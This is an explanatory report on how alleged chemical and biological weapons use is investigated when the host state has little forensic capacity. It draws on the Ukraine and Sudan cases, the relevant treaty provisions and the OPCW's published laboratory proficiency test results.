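# Verifying compliance with agreements when the investigating state lacks forensic capacity

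## What does an investigation need, and who supplies it?

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Much of it is routine, as when inspectors visit a declared chemical plant. Investigating an alleged breach is harder, because somebody has to establish what happened at a particular place and time, often in a state with few specialists. Agreements often rely on states with little forensic capacity, meaning the people, instruments, reference data and procedures needed to turn traces into a finding others will accept.

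In 2024 Ukraine told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that a toxic chemical had struck its border guards near the village of Illinka on 20 September, according to the OPCW's report (2024). Ukraine had a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists approved laboratories in neighbouring Poland, Romania and Russia, but none in Ukraine. An OPCW team came in October, interviewed witnesses and took the three samples away, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Two approved laboratories found CS, a tear gas, and the OPCW published the result on 18 November. Two years later, Ukraine circulated a report that named Russian forces as the attackers.

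The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has 193 parties. It bans chemical weapons and the use of tear gas as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty. Its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, its Executive Council of 41 states considers their reports, and all the parties meet at a yearly Conference.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons but has no verification body. The only international means of investigating an alleged biological attack is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM), which the General Assembly created in 1987. The UNSGM has no standing team, so when a case arises the Secretary-General draws on a roster of experts and laboratories that member states have nominated (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Secretary-General's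 Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*). The UNSGM also covers chemical attacks involving states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

### From the report to the laboratory

An investigation starts when someone notices a possible attack. Under UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, a government that requests a UNSGM mission should supply, as far as it can, the time and place, the weather, the means of delivery, the number of casualties, their early and delayed symptoms, and their response to treatment. Nearly all of this comes from the host state, the state on whose territory the evidence lies, because its medics and soldiers are on the spot. Collecting this information takes few instruments, but it does require a doctor who can tell a chemical injury from smoke inhalation and someone to keep written records.

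The request must then follow a legal route, which affects what investigators may do. Under Article IX of the CWC, a party can accuse another party and ask for a challenge inspection, which three quarters of the Executive Council can block. Under Article X, a party that believes it is the victim can ask for help, and the OPCW's director-general opens the investigation without a vote. The International Peace Institute, a research organisation, noted that by November 2017 no state had used either route for an alleged attack. Ukraine chose a lighter route, a request for technical assistance under Article VIII. Russian diplomats have since argued, as TASS reported in *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*, that technical assistance does not include interviewing witnesses or investigating at all.

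Next, inspectors have to reach the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they may enter any area that the alleged attack could have affected, along with hospitals and refugee camps, and the director-general must explain any delay in sending them beyond 24 hours. But they depend on the host state for safe passage, transport and often interpreters, which nobody else can easily provide in a war. CBRNE Central (2018) reported that after the alleged attack on the Syrian city of Douma in April 2018, gunfire at an advance security detail delayed the OPCW's team for days, while Russian military police, Syrian soldiers and journalists had already been to the area.

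The UNSGM's guidelines, in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), say that if the team cannot enter safely, the Secretary-General should look for evidence in a neighbouring country. If that fails too, he can only evaluate what the accusing state sent, and his report has to acknowledge that nobody could verify it.

At the site, investigators collect munition fragments, soil, water and vegetation, and blood, urine or tissue from victims. They also need control samples from nearby ground, so that a laboratory can tell whether the substance was there before the attack. Sampling requires protective suits, detectors, decontamination equipment and people who can make an unexploded munition safe. The OPCW keeps its own equipment ready, whereas states that nominate experts for a UNSGM mission should equip them as far as possible. Ideally, international experts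 take the samples in both systems, but at Illinka Ukraine took them itself before any OPCW team arrived. OPCW experts had already delivered 70 gas and vapour detectors and trained 20 members of the Ukrainian emergency service in July 2024, according to Rozei (2024), in *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*.

The chain of custody, the documented record of who held a sample from collection to analysis, needs little more than forms, seals, secure and suitably cold storage, and discipline, but it is also the easiest step for an accused state to attack. In the Illinka case, the OPCW team checked Ukraine's documents, digital files and witnesses, and concluded that the chain had been maintained. Russia cast doubt on the chain of custody when the OPCW published a second report on CS in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.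 In its account of a third case, TASS, the Russian state news agency, stressed that only the Ukrainian side had collected the samples.

That point has some methodological merit, but it does not show tampering. International staff can vouch for a sample only from the moment they receive it. For the hours or weeks before that, they depend on the host state's records and on whether other evidence agrees with those records.

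For chemical cases, the OPCW has samples analysed by designated laboratories, which are national laboratories it has approved after repeated tests. In March 2026 there were 29 for environmental samples such as soil, in 24 states, none of them in Africa. Four were temporarily suspended. A laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests and passed its last three. In these tests, laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows. A scientist at Porton Down, the British laboratory, said in Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that a team has 15 days from opening the samples to reporting.

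Analysts mainly use mass spectrometers, which identify a molecule by the masses of its fragments, and they combine several methods so that one confirms another. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories handled a case, which its *Designated Laboratories* describes as a safeguard for their independence. Under the UNSGM guidelines, the host state can normally keep a duplicate of every sample, but it can do little with the duplicate if it has no laboratory of its own.

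### From the laboratory to the judgement

A laboratory result describes only the sample, so finding CS in soil does not by itself establish that a grenade released it, or on which day. Interpreting the result takes toxicologists, doctors, weapons specialists and people who can interview frightened witnesses without leading them. It also takes local knowledge. The UNSGM's list of skills includes knowledge of health conditions in the area before the alleged attack, which foreign experts can hardly acquire on their own in the time they have. In a formal CWC investigation, the team must give the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of its return and a final one within 30 days.

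Chemical analysis can only partly establish attribution, meaning who carried out an attack. Impurities and additives can indicate how an agent was made. After the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun, investigators from the OPCW and the UN linked the sarin to the Syrian government partly through an additive, hexamine. Dan Kaszeta, a chemical defence specialist, told Axios (*Why allegations of chemical weapons use are hard to investigate*) that the decisive evidence was Syria's own declaration of hexamine in its chemical inventory when it joined the OPCW. Attribution therefore requires intelligence, archives and munitions records as well as a laboratory.

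At Illinka, the designated laboratories identified the agent. Ukrainian experts then traced the grenade from a Russian state defence manufacturer through a military arsenal to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. They also relied on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the drone dropping the grenade, as Quell (2026) reported in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. Russia has denied using chemical weapons.

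In its 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK government said the OPCW Secretariat had confirmed that the methodology of Ukraine's report met the Secretariat's standards. The government also called for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. These positions are consistent because the Secretariat's endorsement of Ukraine's methods falls short of an independent finding that Russia was responsible.

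Governments make the final judgement of compliance. The Executive Council can ask a state to put matters right within a set time. On the Council's recommendation, the Conference can suspend a state's rights in the organisation, and in grave cases the Conference refers the matter to the UN Security Council. Individual governments also reach their own verdicts and impose their own sanctions. For this they need lawyers, diplomats and enough technical staff to read a laboratory report critically. A foreign ministry without chemists has to rely on someone else's assessment of the evidence.

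### One government in two roles

An investigation involves three roles. The host state controls access to the site and witnesses and often has the first samples. The investigating state gathers or analyses the evidence. Headquarters, which may be a treaty organisation's secretariat or the government of another party, receives and weighs the finding. In a textbook CWC investigation, the OPCW's own inspectors investigate, so no state has to, but actual investigations do not always follow this model.

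Ukraine was both the host state and the investigating state at Illinka. It also won a seat on the Executive Council for 2026 to 2028 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Україну обрано до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ на 2026–2028 рр*), which gives it one of 41 votes in the body that would consider its own report.

Sudan was the accused, the host and the investigator at the same time. The United States determined in April 2025 that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in its war against the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and announced this in May. Sudan denied it and set up a national committee to investigate. Sudan too had a Council seat at the time, which it will lose when new members begin their term in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

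The United States acted as both investigator and judge. It relied on what it called its own "rigorous, independent technical analysis", sent no investigators to Sudan, and imposed two rounds of sanctions, as The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reported. Such overlaps don't prove a finding wrong, but a reader has to ask which part of it somebody outside the interested government has checked.

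### Capacity, access and will

Headquarters in The Hague may receive a thin report or an empty file from a host state for any of three reasons. The state may lack a laboratory, trained samplers or reference data. The site may lie across a front line or be too dangerous to enter. Or the government may prefer not to find out what happened, or may know and prefer not to say.

Sudan in late 2026 could fit any of these descriptions. One alleged attack, in September 2024, was on the Al-Jaili oil refinery north of Khartoum. The Rapid Support Forces held the area at the time, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026), so the government could hardly have taken samples then. Former OPCW officials, who also had no access, interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. They judged the accounts of toxic exposure credible but could not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had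 used a chemical weapon.

Sudan's delegates asked the 2026 Conference for technical assistance and capacity-building for states in conflict, according to *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Sudanese state news agency SUNA. The United States saw a lack of will on Sudan's part, rejected the national committee as a substitute for independent verification, and demanded immediate entry for inspectors.

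News reports disagreed about who had failed to supply information. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) quotes the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, telling the Conference that "no detailed information has been shared with the secretariat". The Leader presented this as a failure by Sudan to answer, while SUNA's *OIAC* (2026) presented it as proof that the accusers had submitted no evidence. Dallafior had urged every state with relevant evidence to hand it over, confidentially if necessary, and was still waiting for Sudan's findings.

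The right remedy depends on what is blocking the investigation. Training, equipment and foreign laboratories help a state that lacks capacity, but they don't help investigators cross a front line. That requires a ceasefire or a security guarantee, or investigators can interview people across the border instead. If the government is unwilling, more training may only give it a reason to ask for more time. Pressure is more useful, as are investigators the government does not control. Sanctions will not help a government that is willing to investigate but has no laboratory.

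One way to test whether a government is unable or unwilling to investigate is to offer the help it lacks. Ukraine had no designated laboratory, asked for help and handed over its samples, which suggests that capacity was the obstacle. Dallafior has offered technical assistance to Sudan's national investigation. Sudan says it also proposed a field inquiry with visiting experts and that the Americans never replied. If Sudan accepts the OPCW's help and detailed findings follow, a lack of capacity will look more likely. A refusal would be weaker evidence of unwillingness than it seems, because governments at war also turn away foreign experts for security reasons.

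Agreements on artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty. Suppose states agreed to limit compute, the processing capacity used to train AI models. Evidence of a breach would be in a data centre's chips, power records and training logs. The host state might employ nobody who can read the logs, have no legal right to enter a building that a foreign company runs, or prefer to leave a valuable investor alone. The other parties would get the same uninformative report in each case, and they would have no network of tested laboratories like the OPCW's to which they could send the logs.

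## Do treaties and their headquarters assume that every party can investigate equally well?

When a state sends an uninformative report, the treaty's headquarters needs to know how well that state was able to investigate, but few agreements help it find out. None of the main treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons obliges a party to have a forensic laboratory, and several let a party ask for help. But they often set the same deadlines for every party, and only nuclear safeguards agreements require inspectors to judge how good a state's own controls are.

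### Chemical weapons

Article VII of the CWC requires each party to make the banned activities a crime, set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW, report the laws it has passed, and help the Technical Secretariat. A government can do all of this with a few lawyers and a small office. The article does not mention samplers, instruments or laboratories.

Article IX is more demanding. When one party asks another to explain something suspicious, the other must reply within 10 days. The reply must contain "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and explain how that information settles the matter. The same limit applies if the question goes through the Executive Council. A state that has to send samples abroad gets no extra time, although the OPCW's proficiency tests allow 15 days for the analysis alone.

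A state is not automatically found in violation if its answer is inadequate. The party that asked can demand a further reply, and the Council can then have the director-general set up a group of experts to examine the available information and write a factual report. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the same party can ask for a special session of all the parties. Expert help therefore comes only in the second round, and only if the party that asked is dissatisfied with the first answer. An accused state that wants help earlier has to request technical assistance separately, under Article VIII.

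Every party also has the same right to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. If the request is incomplete, the director-general must help the requesting state complete it, which helps small foreign ministries. But the requesting state must supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, and the Council can later consider whether it abused the right and should pay part of the cost. That risk is lower for a government with satellites and chemists than for one relying on the accounts of a few villagers. The inspected state must make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance", which is difficult if its records are poor.

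The rules for investigating alleged use are easier for weak states to meet. Under Part XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, a state that requests an investigation has to give details only "to the extent possible" and can add to them at any time. The OPCW's team collects the samples, and the host state helps only at the team's request and under its supervision. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* states that the annexes are as binding as the articles. So when the OPCW runs a full investigation, the host state needs little forensic capacity, and its main contribution is access.

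Outside such an investigation, "assistance" under Article X is narrower than the word suggests. It means detectors, protective and decontamination equipment, antidotes, and advice on using them. These protect people during and after an attack but do not establish what the substance was. The Secretariat must also offer expert advice on protection, but only "within the resources available to it".

The drafters allowed for parties that cannot pay. A party two full years behind on its contributions loses its vote, but the Conference can let it vote if the failure to pay is "due to conditions beyond the control of the member". Article IX has no similar provision for a state that cannot investigate.

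### Biological weapons

The BWC offers even less to a state with little forensic capacity. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Later review conferences added a procedure for this. According to UN Geneva, any party can call a consultative meeting, which should open within 60 days, and can request "specialized assistance" through the United Nations. States have used the procedure twice.

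In 1997 Cuba brought a complaint against the United States. At the meeting to consider it, each side had 30 minutes to argue its case, and 13 parties later sent in written observations. Expert help was formally available, but only if a party requested it, and none did. The meeting's officers reported that they had reached no definitive conclusion.

Article VI of the BWC, reprinted in a United Nations (2004) background document, lets a party complain to the UN Security Council and says the complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The accuser therefore bears the burden of proof before any investigation starts, and because the BWC has no inspectorate, it has no international staff to help gather this evidence. Article VII, on assistance to a party in danger, comes too late to help with this, because the other parties owe assistance only if the Security Council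 decides that a violation has exposed the party to danger. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, noted that the parties hardly looked at the article for decades after 1975.

In 2022 Russia, a much stronger state, used both routes, calling a consultative meeting and complaining to the Security Council about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American funding. It relied on documents that it had supposedly recovered from captured laboratories, according to Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, who treats the case as disinformation. Ukraine and the United States firmly denied the allegations, as *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, records. A state with the means to compile a thick file can therefore still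 make a false accusation.

The UNSGM guidelines, which experts wrote for the United Nations in 1989, make more allowances. They ask governments to supply information "as available", and they let a state nominate an expert it cannot equip, since other states can lend the equipment. But they expect a good deal of the host state during an on-site investigation. It should secure the site, preserve munition fragments and victims' blood and urine, find the casualties and witnesses, and provide a safe place to work, such as a laboratory. These are all recommendations, which no state has to follow.

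### Nuclear tests and nuclear material

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but has not entered into force. Its International Data Centre in Vienna collects signals from a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and airborne radioactive particles. The centre processes the signals and sends the results to every participating state, but the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of an event to the parties.

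To make that judgement, a government needs a national data centre with staff who can interpret the signals it receives. The International Data Centre must help a party to develop one on request. A state without seismologists still gets the same data as the United States, and it can accept the International Data Centre's analysis or an ally's. But parties may also use information from their own satellites and other national means, which few of them have. If the treaty were in force, 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to vote for an on-site inspection, and some of them would be relying on other governments' readings of the evidence.

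Nuclear safeguards adjust the most for differences in capacity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states without nuclear weapons to check that they do not divert uranium or plutonium to bombs. Its model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires each state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, including ways to measure the material, estimate measurement errors and take a physical inventory. An IAEA article explains that when negotiators worked this out in 1970, they intended each national organisation to lay the foundations for international safeguards "as far as possible".

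Under paragraph 7, IAEA inspectors check the findings of the state's accounting system, partly with their own measurements, and the Agency must "take due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system". Iran's agreement with the IAEA contains the same sentence, but names Iran. Under paragraph 81, the quality of the state's system is one of the criteria for the number, length and intensity of routine inspections. The inspectors consider whether the system is independent of the people who run the plants, whether reports arrive promptly, and whether the figures agree with the Agency's own.

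Inspectors should do more checking in a state with weak accounts, but the question they have to answer stays the same. This is a sensible way to adjust for capacity, since a lower standard of proof for poor states would make their reports worth less to everyone.

Good bookkeeping justifies some trust in a state's figures for its declared material, but it does not show that the state has declared everything. For about 20 years IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, and in 1991 they found that Iraq had been running a hidden nuclear programme. In March 1995 the Agency's Board of Governors reiterated that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare, according to the IAEA (2013).

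The table sorts the agreements by how they treat a party with little capacity. The CWC appears twice because its drafters took different approaches in different clauses.

| Agreement | Treatment of weak capacity | Clause that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| CWC, clarification (Article IX) | Assumes equal capacity | Every party has 10 days to give a sufficient answer |
| CWC, alleged use (Verification Annex, Part XI) | Adjusts | Details "to the extent possible"; the OPCW's team takes the samples |
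| BWC (Articles V and VI) | No provision in the treaty | The accuser should bring "all possible evidence" |
| UNSGM guidelines | Adjust for the request, expect more at the site | Information "as available"; the host preserves the site and samples |
| Test-Ban Treaty | Adjusts for analysis, assumes that each party can judge | Shared data and help on request; final judgement left to the parties |
| IAEA safeguards (INFCIRC/153) | Adjusts | Amount of inspection depends partly on the state's own system |

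### How a headquarters can misread a report

It is dangerous to read "no evidence found" as "nothing happened" when investigators have little forensic capacity. Suppose a state's investigators never report an attack that did not take place, but would find proof of only one real attack in five. They would find nothing in every case without an attack and in 80% of cases with one, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that no attack took place. If they would find proof of nine attacks in ten, finding nothing would be strong evidence.

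To judge what investigators could have found, a reader of the file needs to know how soon they reached the site, what they sampled, and which substances their instruments could detect. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers only part of this, by requiring the final report of a challenge inspection to assess the access and cooperation that the inspected state granted. No such rule requires an assessment of what a national investigation could technically detect, although the problem is worst in national investigations.

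Nuclear safeguards have a better rule. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board of Governors can act without proving a diversion if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board must weigh the degree of assurance the inspections provided and give the state a chance to offer reassurance. When inspectors report how much material they cannot account for, they must also state the limits of accuracy of their figures. Under these rules, an inconclusive inspection counts as a result and leads to further investigation.

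The UNSGM guidelines allow the same distinction. The team can report how far it has substantiated the alleged events and estimate how likely it is that they took place, and any member can add a dissenting opinion. A headquarters that wants a plain yes or no will lose this information when it summarises the report for ministers.

Identical deadlines and forms also create the risk that headquarters mistakes a state's poverty for evasion or a weak case. The UNSGM's list of information to report has 14 headings, from geographic coordinates to the results of any analyses. A state with one district hospital will leave more of them blank than a state with an army laboratory. The Secretary-General is to base the decision to investigate partly on the "sufficiency, conclusiveness and credibility" of this information. If it is unclear, the government should clarify it within 24 to 36 hours, and if doubts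 remain, the Secretary-General may conclude that further investigation is not warranted. The case of a real attack on a badly equipped state could therefore be dropped before anyone had visited the site.

Deadlines are short because chemical traces fade, patients recover or die, and a guilty government would use another month to clean up. But the CWC allows the OPCW more flexibility than it allows the parties. When a state asks for help under Article X, the director-general has 72 hours to complete an investigation. If he needs more time, he sends an interim report and can extend the work by further periods of up to 72 hours each. A headquarters could treat a state's reply the same way. The state would answer on time with what it has, list what it could not do, and ask for help with the rest. Its duty to preserve the site and admit inspectors would apply at once.

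The number of laboratories nominated to the UNSGM also does not show how capable they are. The 1989 nomination form covers a laboratory's fields of expertise, equipment, experience and fees, but not test results. The experts recommended comparative tests to find out what the laboratories could do, but they wanted the assessments to go only to the Secretary-General, except that a state could request a summary about its own laboratories if it suspected a mistake. Other governments would therefore see a list of nominations and have no way to tell a strong laboratory from a weak one.

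Self-reported scores have the same weakness. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, require every party to be able to detect, assess and report outbreaks. Each government scores its own abilities in a yearly report to the WHO. Since 2016 governments have also been able to invite a joint external evaluation, in which foreign experts and national officials review the evidence together and agree on scores from 1 to 5.

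A large gap between the two scores should make the WHO cautious about the government's own score, but it does not by itself prove that the government exaggerated. The returns and the evaluations use different questions and often cover different years. External evaluation is voluntary, so the governments that accept it may be unusually open, and the host's officials help settle the scores. Even an accurate high score would give a weapons investigator only part of the information needed, because a ministry can be good at spotting outbreaks without knowing how to keep a chain of custody.

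Headquarters can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss sound work because it comes from a poor state. The UNSGM guidelines rank samples that the international team collects and keeps in its own custody as "of greatest value". This ranking is reasonable, but it can lead headquarters to habitually ignore all other evidence. Anyone who had rejected the Illinka samples because Ukraine collected them would have lost a finding that the OPCW's examination supported.

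An objection to a national finding should therefore name the specific fault, such as a broken seal, a missing control sample or a method that cannot tell two substances apart. Others can then check the objection, and sometimes repair the fault by analysing a duplicate sample, which they cannot do if the objection is only that the country has no proper laboratories. A government that pleads incapacity, as Sudan might for its national committee, should likewise have to name the step it cannot carry out, so that others can offer to do it.

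Headquarters may itself lack the skills to judge technical findings. When the Secretary-General sent the 1989 guidelines to the General Assembly, he wrote that the issues were so complex and technical that he was "not in a position to pass judgement" on all of the experts' work. The guidelines give him a panel of consultants to help with this. Most foreign ministries have no such panel, so their view of a weak state's report may depend on which ally explains it.

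### What formal equality protects

The equal treatment of parties is deliberate. Each CWC party has one vote in the Conference and can demand an inspection of any other party. When the Executive Council votes on whether to block a challenge inspection, neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. In principle, a small state can therefore have inspectors sent to a great power without first showing that it has comparable laboratories. If rights depended on capacity, the states with the most chemists would have the most power to accuse.

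Equal duties also matter because a government that could owe less by having less capacity would have a motive to stay incapable. Serbin (2025), in *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition*, points out that the ban on using chemical weapons is also part of customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice. Such law generally applies equally to every state, so lacking a laboratory does not excuse a state for using sarin.

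Treating all parties as equally able to investigate also protects weak states from suspicion. If a headquarters graded its members' ability, it would have to publish the grades or keep them secret. Published grades would show an attacker where an attack would be hardest to prove, and would give any accused government a reason to reject a poor neighbour's evidence. Secret grades would avoid both problems but leave the other parties unable to weigh a report properly. The parties would also quarrel over who does the grading.

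These are strong arguments for equal rights and duties, but much weaker ones for giving every finding equal weight. A court applies the same law to every witness but still considers how far each one was from the events they describe.

The IAEA has tried to adapt safeguards to individual states while treating states equally. It draws up a separate safeguards approach for individual states, and its practical guide for national authorities expects "a variety of approaches" because nuclear programmes differ in size and complexity. But the IAEA (2014) also committed itself to using uniform processes and working "in a consistent and non-discriminatory manner" for all states with the same type of agreement, and it ruled out any change in how it interprets their existing rights and obligations. This assurance was necessary because a state that receives more inspections than its neighbour will want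 to know why, and it can dispute the judgement that its system is weaker.

The OPCW avoids much of this quarrel by testing laboratories rather than grading states. But the tests begin when a sealed container arrives at a laboratory, so headquarters learns nothing from them about the state's doctors, samplers and record-keepers, whose work determines what is in the container.

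## How unequal are the laboratories, and how much does that weaken a finding?

The OPCW publishes each laboratory's environmental test results by name, so anyone can compare laboratories that analysed the same samples. The best laboratories perform far better than the weakest, and their ranking does not closely follow national wealth. How much a weak laboratory damages a finding depends largely on what happened to the evidence before it arrived.

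### How a laboratory becomes designated

The OPCW designates laboratories separately for environmental samples, such as soil, and biomedical samples, such as blood. Biomedical work needs more sensitive instruments and experience with biological material. Any laboratory in a state party to the CWC can seek either designation.

For a proficiency test, the organisers "spike" ordinary material, such as soil, by adding chemicals that would point to a chemical weapon. According to a presentation from a conference of AFAD, Türkiye's disaster management agency, each laboratory also receives a blank and a control. The blank is similar material with nothing added, so analysts can tell what the soil already contained. The control contains known chemicals, so they can check that their procedure works.

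A laboratory earns an A if it identifies every spiked chemical and supplies enough data to prove each identification. In the latest test, a laboratory that fell short on one chemical out of seven got a B. A laboratory that identified more than it missed got a C, and one that identified fewer than half got a D.

To be designated, a laboratory must score three A's, or two A's and a B, on its last three tests. After that, it normally has to take a test at least once every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in both cases stops sending it real samples.

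This rule is strict. Suppose each test contains seven chemicals and a laboratory has a 95% chance of scoring on each. It would get an A in about 70% of tests and satisfy the rule in about 72% of runs of three tests. A laboratory with a 99% chance per chemical would satisfy it 98% of the time, and one with an 84% chance only 13% of the time. These figures are rough because real chemicals are not equally difficult. Given these odds, a laboratory that has kept its designation for years is almost certainly very good. A single suspension is much weaker evidence that a laboratory is poor, because a good laboratory will sometimes have a bad year.

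Of the 29 laboratories on the environmental list of March 2026, 15 are in Europe, counting Russia and Türkiye, and ten are elsewhere in Asia. The United States has two, and Brazil and Australia have one each. Algeria's gendarmerie laboratory joined the OPCW's network in 2024 but is not on this list. The list changes often. It had 30 laboratories in August 2024 (OPCW, 2024), and the OPCW has scheduled more tests for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

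The OPCW does not name the four suspended laboratories, but it publishes each laboratory's recent ratings. Only four laboratories have a C or a D in those ratings: one of India's two, and those of Japan, Poland and Romania. These are probably the suspended ones.

### What the latest chemical test found

The 58th official test, which the OPCW (2026) ran from October 2025 to March 2026, contained seven chemicals. Most were substances that occur with chemical weapons or remain after the weapons break down. Thiodiglycol, for example, forms when mustard gas reacts with water. Investigators who arrive weeks after an attack may find only these breakdown products.

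Governments in 25 states nominated 32 laboratories. Two of these, in South Korea and Spain, helped to run the test and each received an A for that. Another 25 took the test for a rating, and five took it as an unrated trial. Including the two that helped to run it, 14 laboratories received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. The table gives a selection.

| Laboratory | Chemicals reported, out of 7 | Backed by enough data | Rating |
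|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, defence laboratory | 7 | 7 | A |
| Slovakia, military laboratory | 7 | 7 | A |
| Nigeria, food and drug regulator | 7 | 6 | B |
| South Africa, Protechnik | 7 | 6 | B |
| Japan, army chemical school | 6 | 6 | B |
| Italy, customs laboratory | 6 | 5 | C |
| Morocco, gendarmerie | 7 | 5 | C |
| Malaysia, Department of Chemistry | 7 | 4 | C |
| Malaysia, defence research institute | 4 | 1 | D |
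| Hungary, military laboratory | 7 | 0 | D |
| Morocco, police laboratory | 7 | 7 | Unrated trial |
| Kenya, Government Chemist | 4 | 3 | Unrated trial |
| Tanzania, Government Chemist | 6 | 0 | Unrated trial |

The 30 laboratories that analysed the samples reported 201 of a possible 210 chemicals (96%) but supplied enough data for only 171 (81%). Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received credit for none because its data were insufficient. Tanzania's reported six, with insufficient data for all of them.

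If a laboratory like Hungary's reports to headquarters that the soil contains a breakdown product of mustard gas, it may well be right, and a doctor treating the victims could use the result. But an accused government could fairly object that the laboratory had not proved it. Headquarters could settle the objection by asking for the raw data or a second analysis.

National wealth doesn't predict these results well. Laboratories in Iran, Pakistan and India got A's. Nigeria's food and drug regulator got the same rating as the Japanese army's chemical school, and did better than the Italian customs laboratory. Results also vary within countries. Indian laboratories got one A and two B's, and Morocco's police laboratory found and documented all seven chemicals, while the gendarmerie's did so for five. Anyone judging a finding therefore needs to know which laboratory did the analysis, not only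 which country it is in.

Designation is a much better guide. Eleven designated laboratories in good standing took the test for a rating, and all 11 got an A. The 11 laboratories with no designation got one A (Slovakia's), five B's, three C's and two D's. The other three, probably suspended laboratories, each got a B. The comparison is partly circular, because the OPCW drew up its March list after the test and would have suspended a laboratory that had just done badly. But a laboratory would not have lost its place for a single B, and none of the 11 designated laboratories in good standing got one.

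Nine of the 25 rated laboratories reported N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine without enough data to prove its presence, and this one chemical accounts for five of the eight B grades. Laboratories can therefore share a weakness. If two of them analyse parts of the same sample, as the OPCW arranges in real cases, and both fail to find a substance, the second result adds less assurance than it seems to.

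The OPCW recorded no false positives in this test, meaning that no laboratory reported a relevant chemical that was not there. The OPCW requires any laboratory that reports a false positive or misses a chemical to explain in writing what caused the error and what it has done about it before it may enter the next test.

### Toxins and germs

The OPCW does not yet designate laboratories for toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but it has run two trial tests. The first, from August 2024 to March 2025, used saxitoxin, a small molecule that makes some shellfish deadly. The organisers added it to apple juice and to a liquid for growing algae, at 200 and 40 billionths of a gram per millilitre (OPCW presentation, 2025). Of the 25 regular participants, 22 got an A, one a B, one a D and one an F (OPCW evaluation, 2025). Participants also reported four false positives.

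The *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2025) from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, gives a different account. It states that 27 laboratories took part, four of them reported false positives, and 88% showed proficiency. But 88% is exactly 22 out of 25, whereas 22 or 23 out of 27 would be 81% or 85%. The OPCW counted four false-positive chemicals, and only two laboratories did worse than a B, so probably only one or two laboratories raised false alarms, or 4% to 8% of the participants.

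The second trial, which ended in March 2026, used ricin, a much larger molecule from castor beans that calls for different methods. The OPCW (2026) gave 21 A's, three B's and two D's to 26 laboratories, and recorded no false positives. Governments had nominated 31 laboratories, but after the samples arrived, three withdrew with a justification and two switched to an unrated trial. One of those two never submitted a report. The ratings therefore leave out nearly one in six of the nominated laboratories.

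There is no official test for bacteria and viruses. The closest equivalent is RefBio, a series of exercises that Germany's Robert Koch Institute has run since 2017, mainly for laboratories nominated by governments to the UNSGM. Spiez Laboratory summarised the most recent results.

| Exercise | Identifying the agent | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plague bacterium, 2024–25 | Most of 30 laboratories correct | Strain in live samples: 5 of 19 laboratories failed. Strain in killed samples: 53–60% correct |
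| Filoviruses (the Ebola family), 2024–25 | Positive and negative samples all correct; species 97.3% correct | Strain: 93.4% correct among laboratories that tried |
| Filovirus genome data, 2024 training | High for species | Describing genetic engineering: below 90%, and 57% for one data set |
| Staphylococcus toxins, 2024 | 90% of positive and 98.4% of negative samples correct | Measuring the amount: 87.8% correct, and 64.7% for the hardest sample |

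Most laboratories can identify the species of germ in a sample, but many have more difficulty identifying the strain, the particular variety within a species, or detecting deliberate changes to its genes. An investigation of an alleged attack often depends on these details. Plague, for example, occurs naturally, so finding the plague bacterium in a patient does not show that anyone released it. A strain that matches a laboratory's collection, or an inserted gene that has no natural explanation, would be much stronger evidence.

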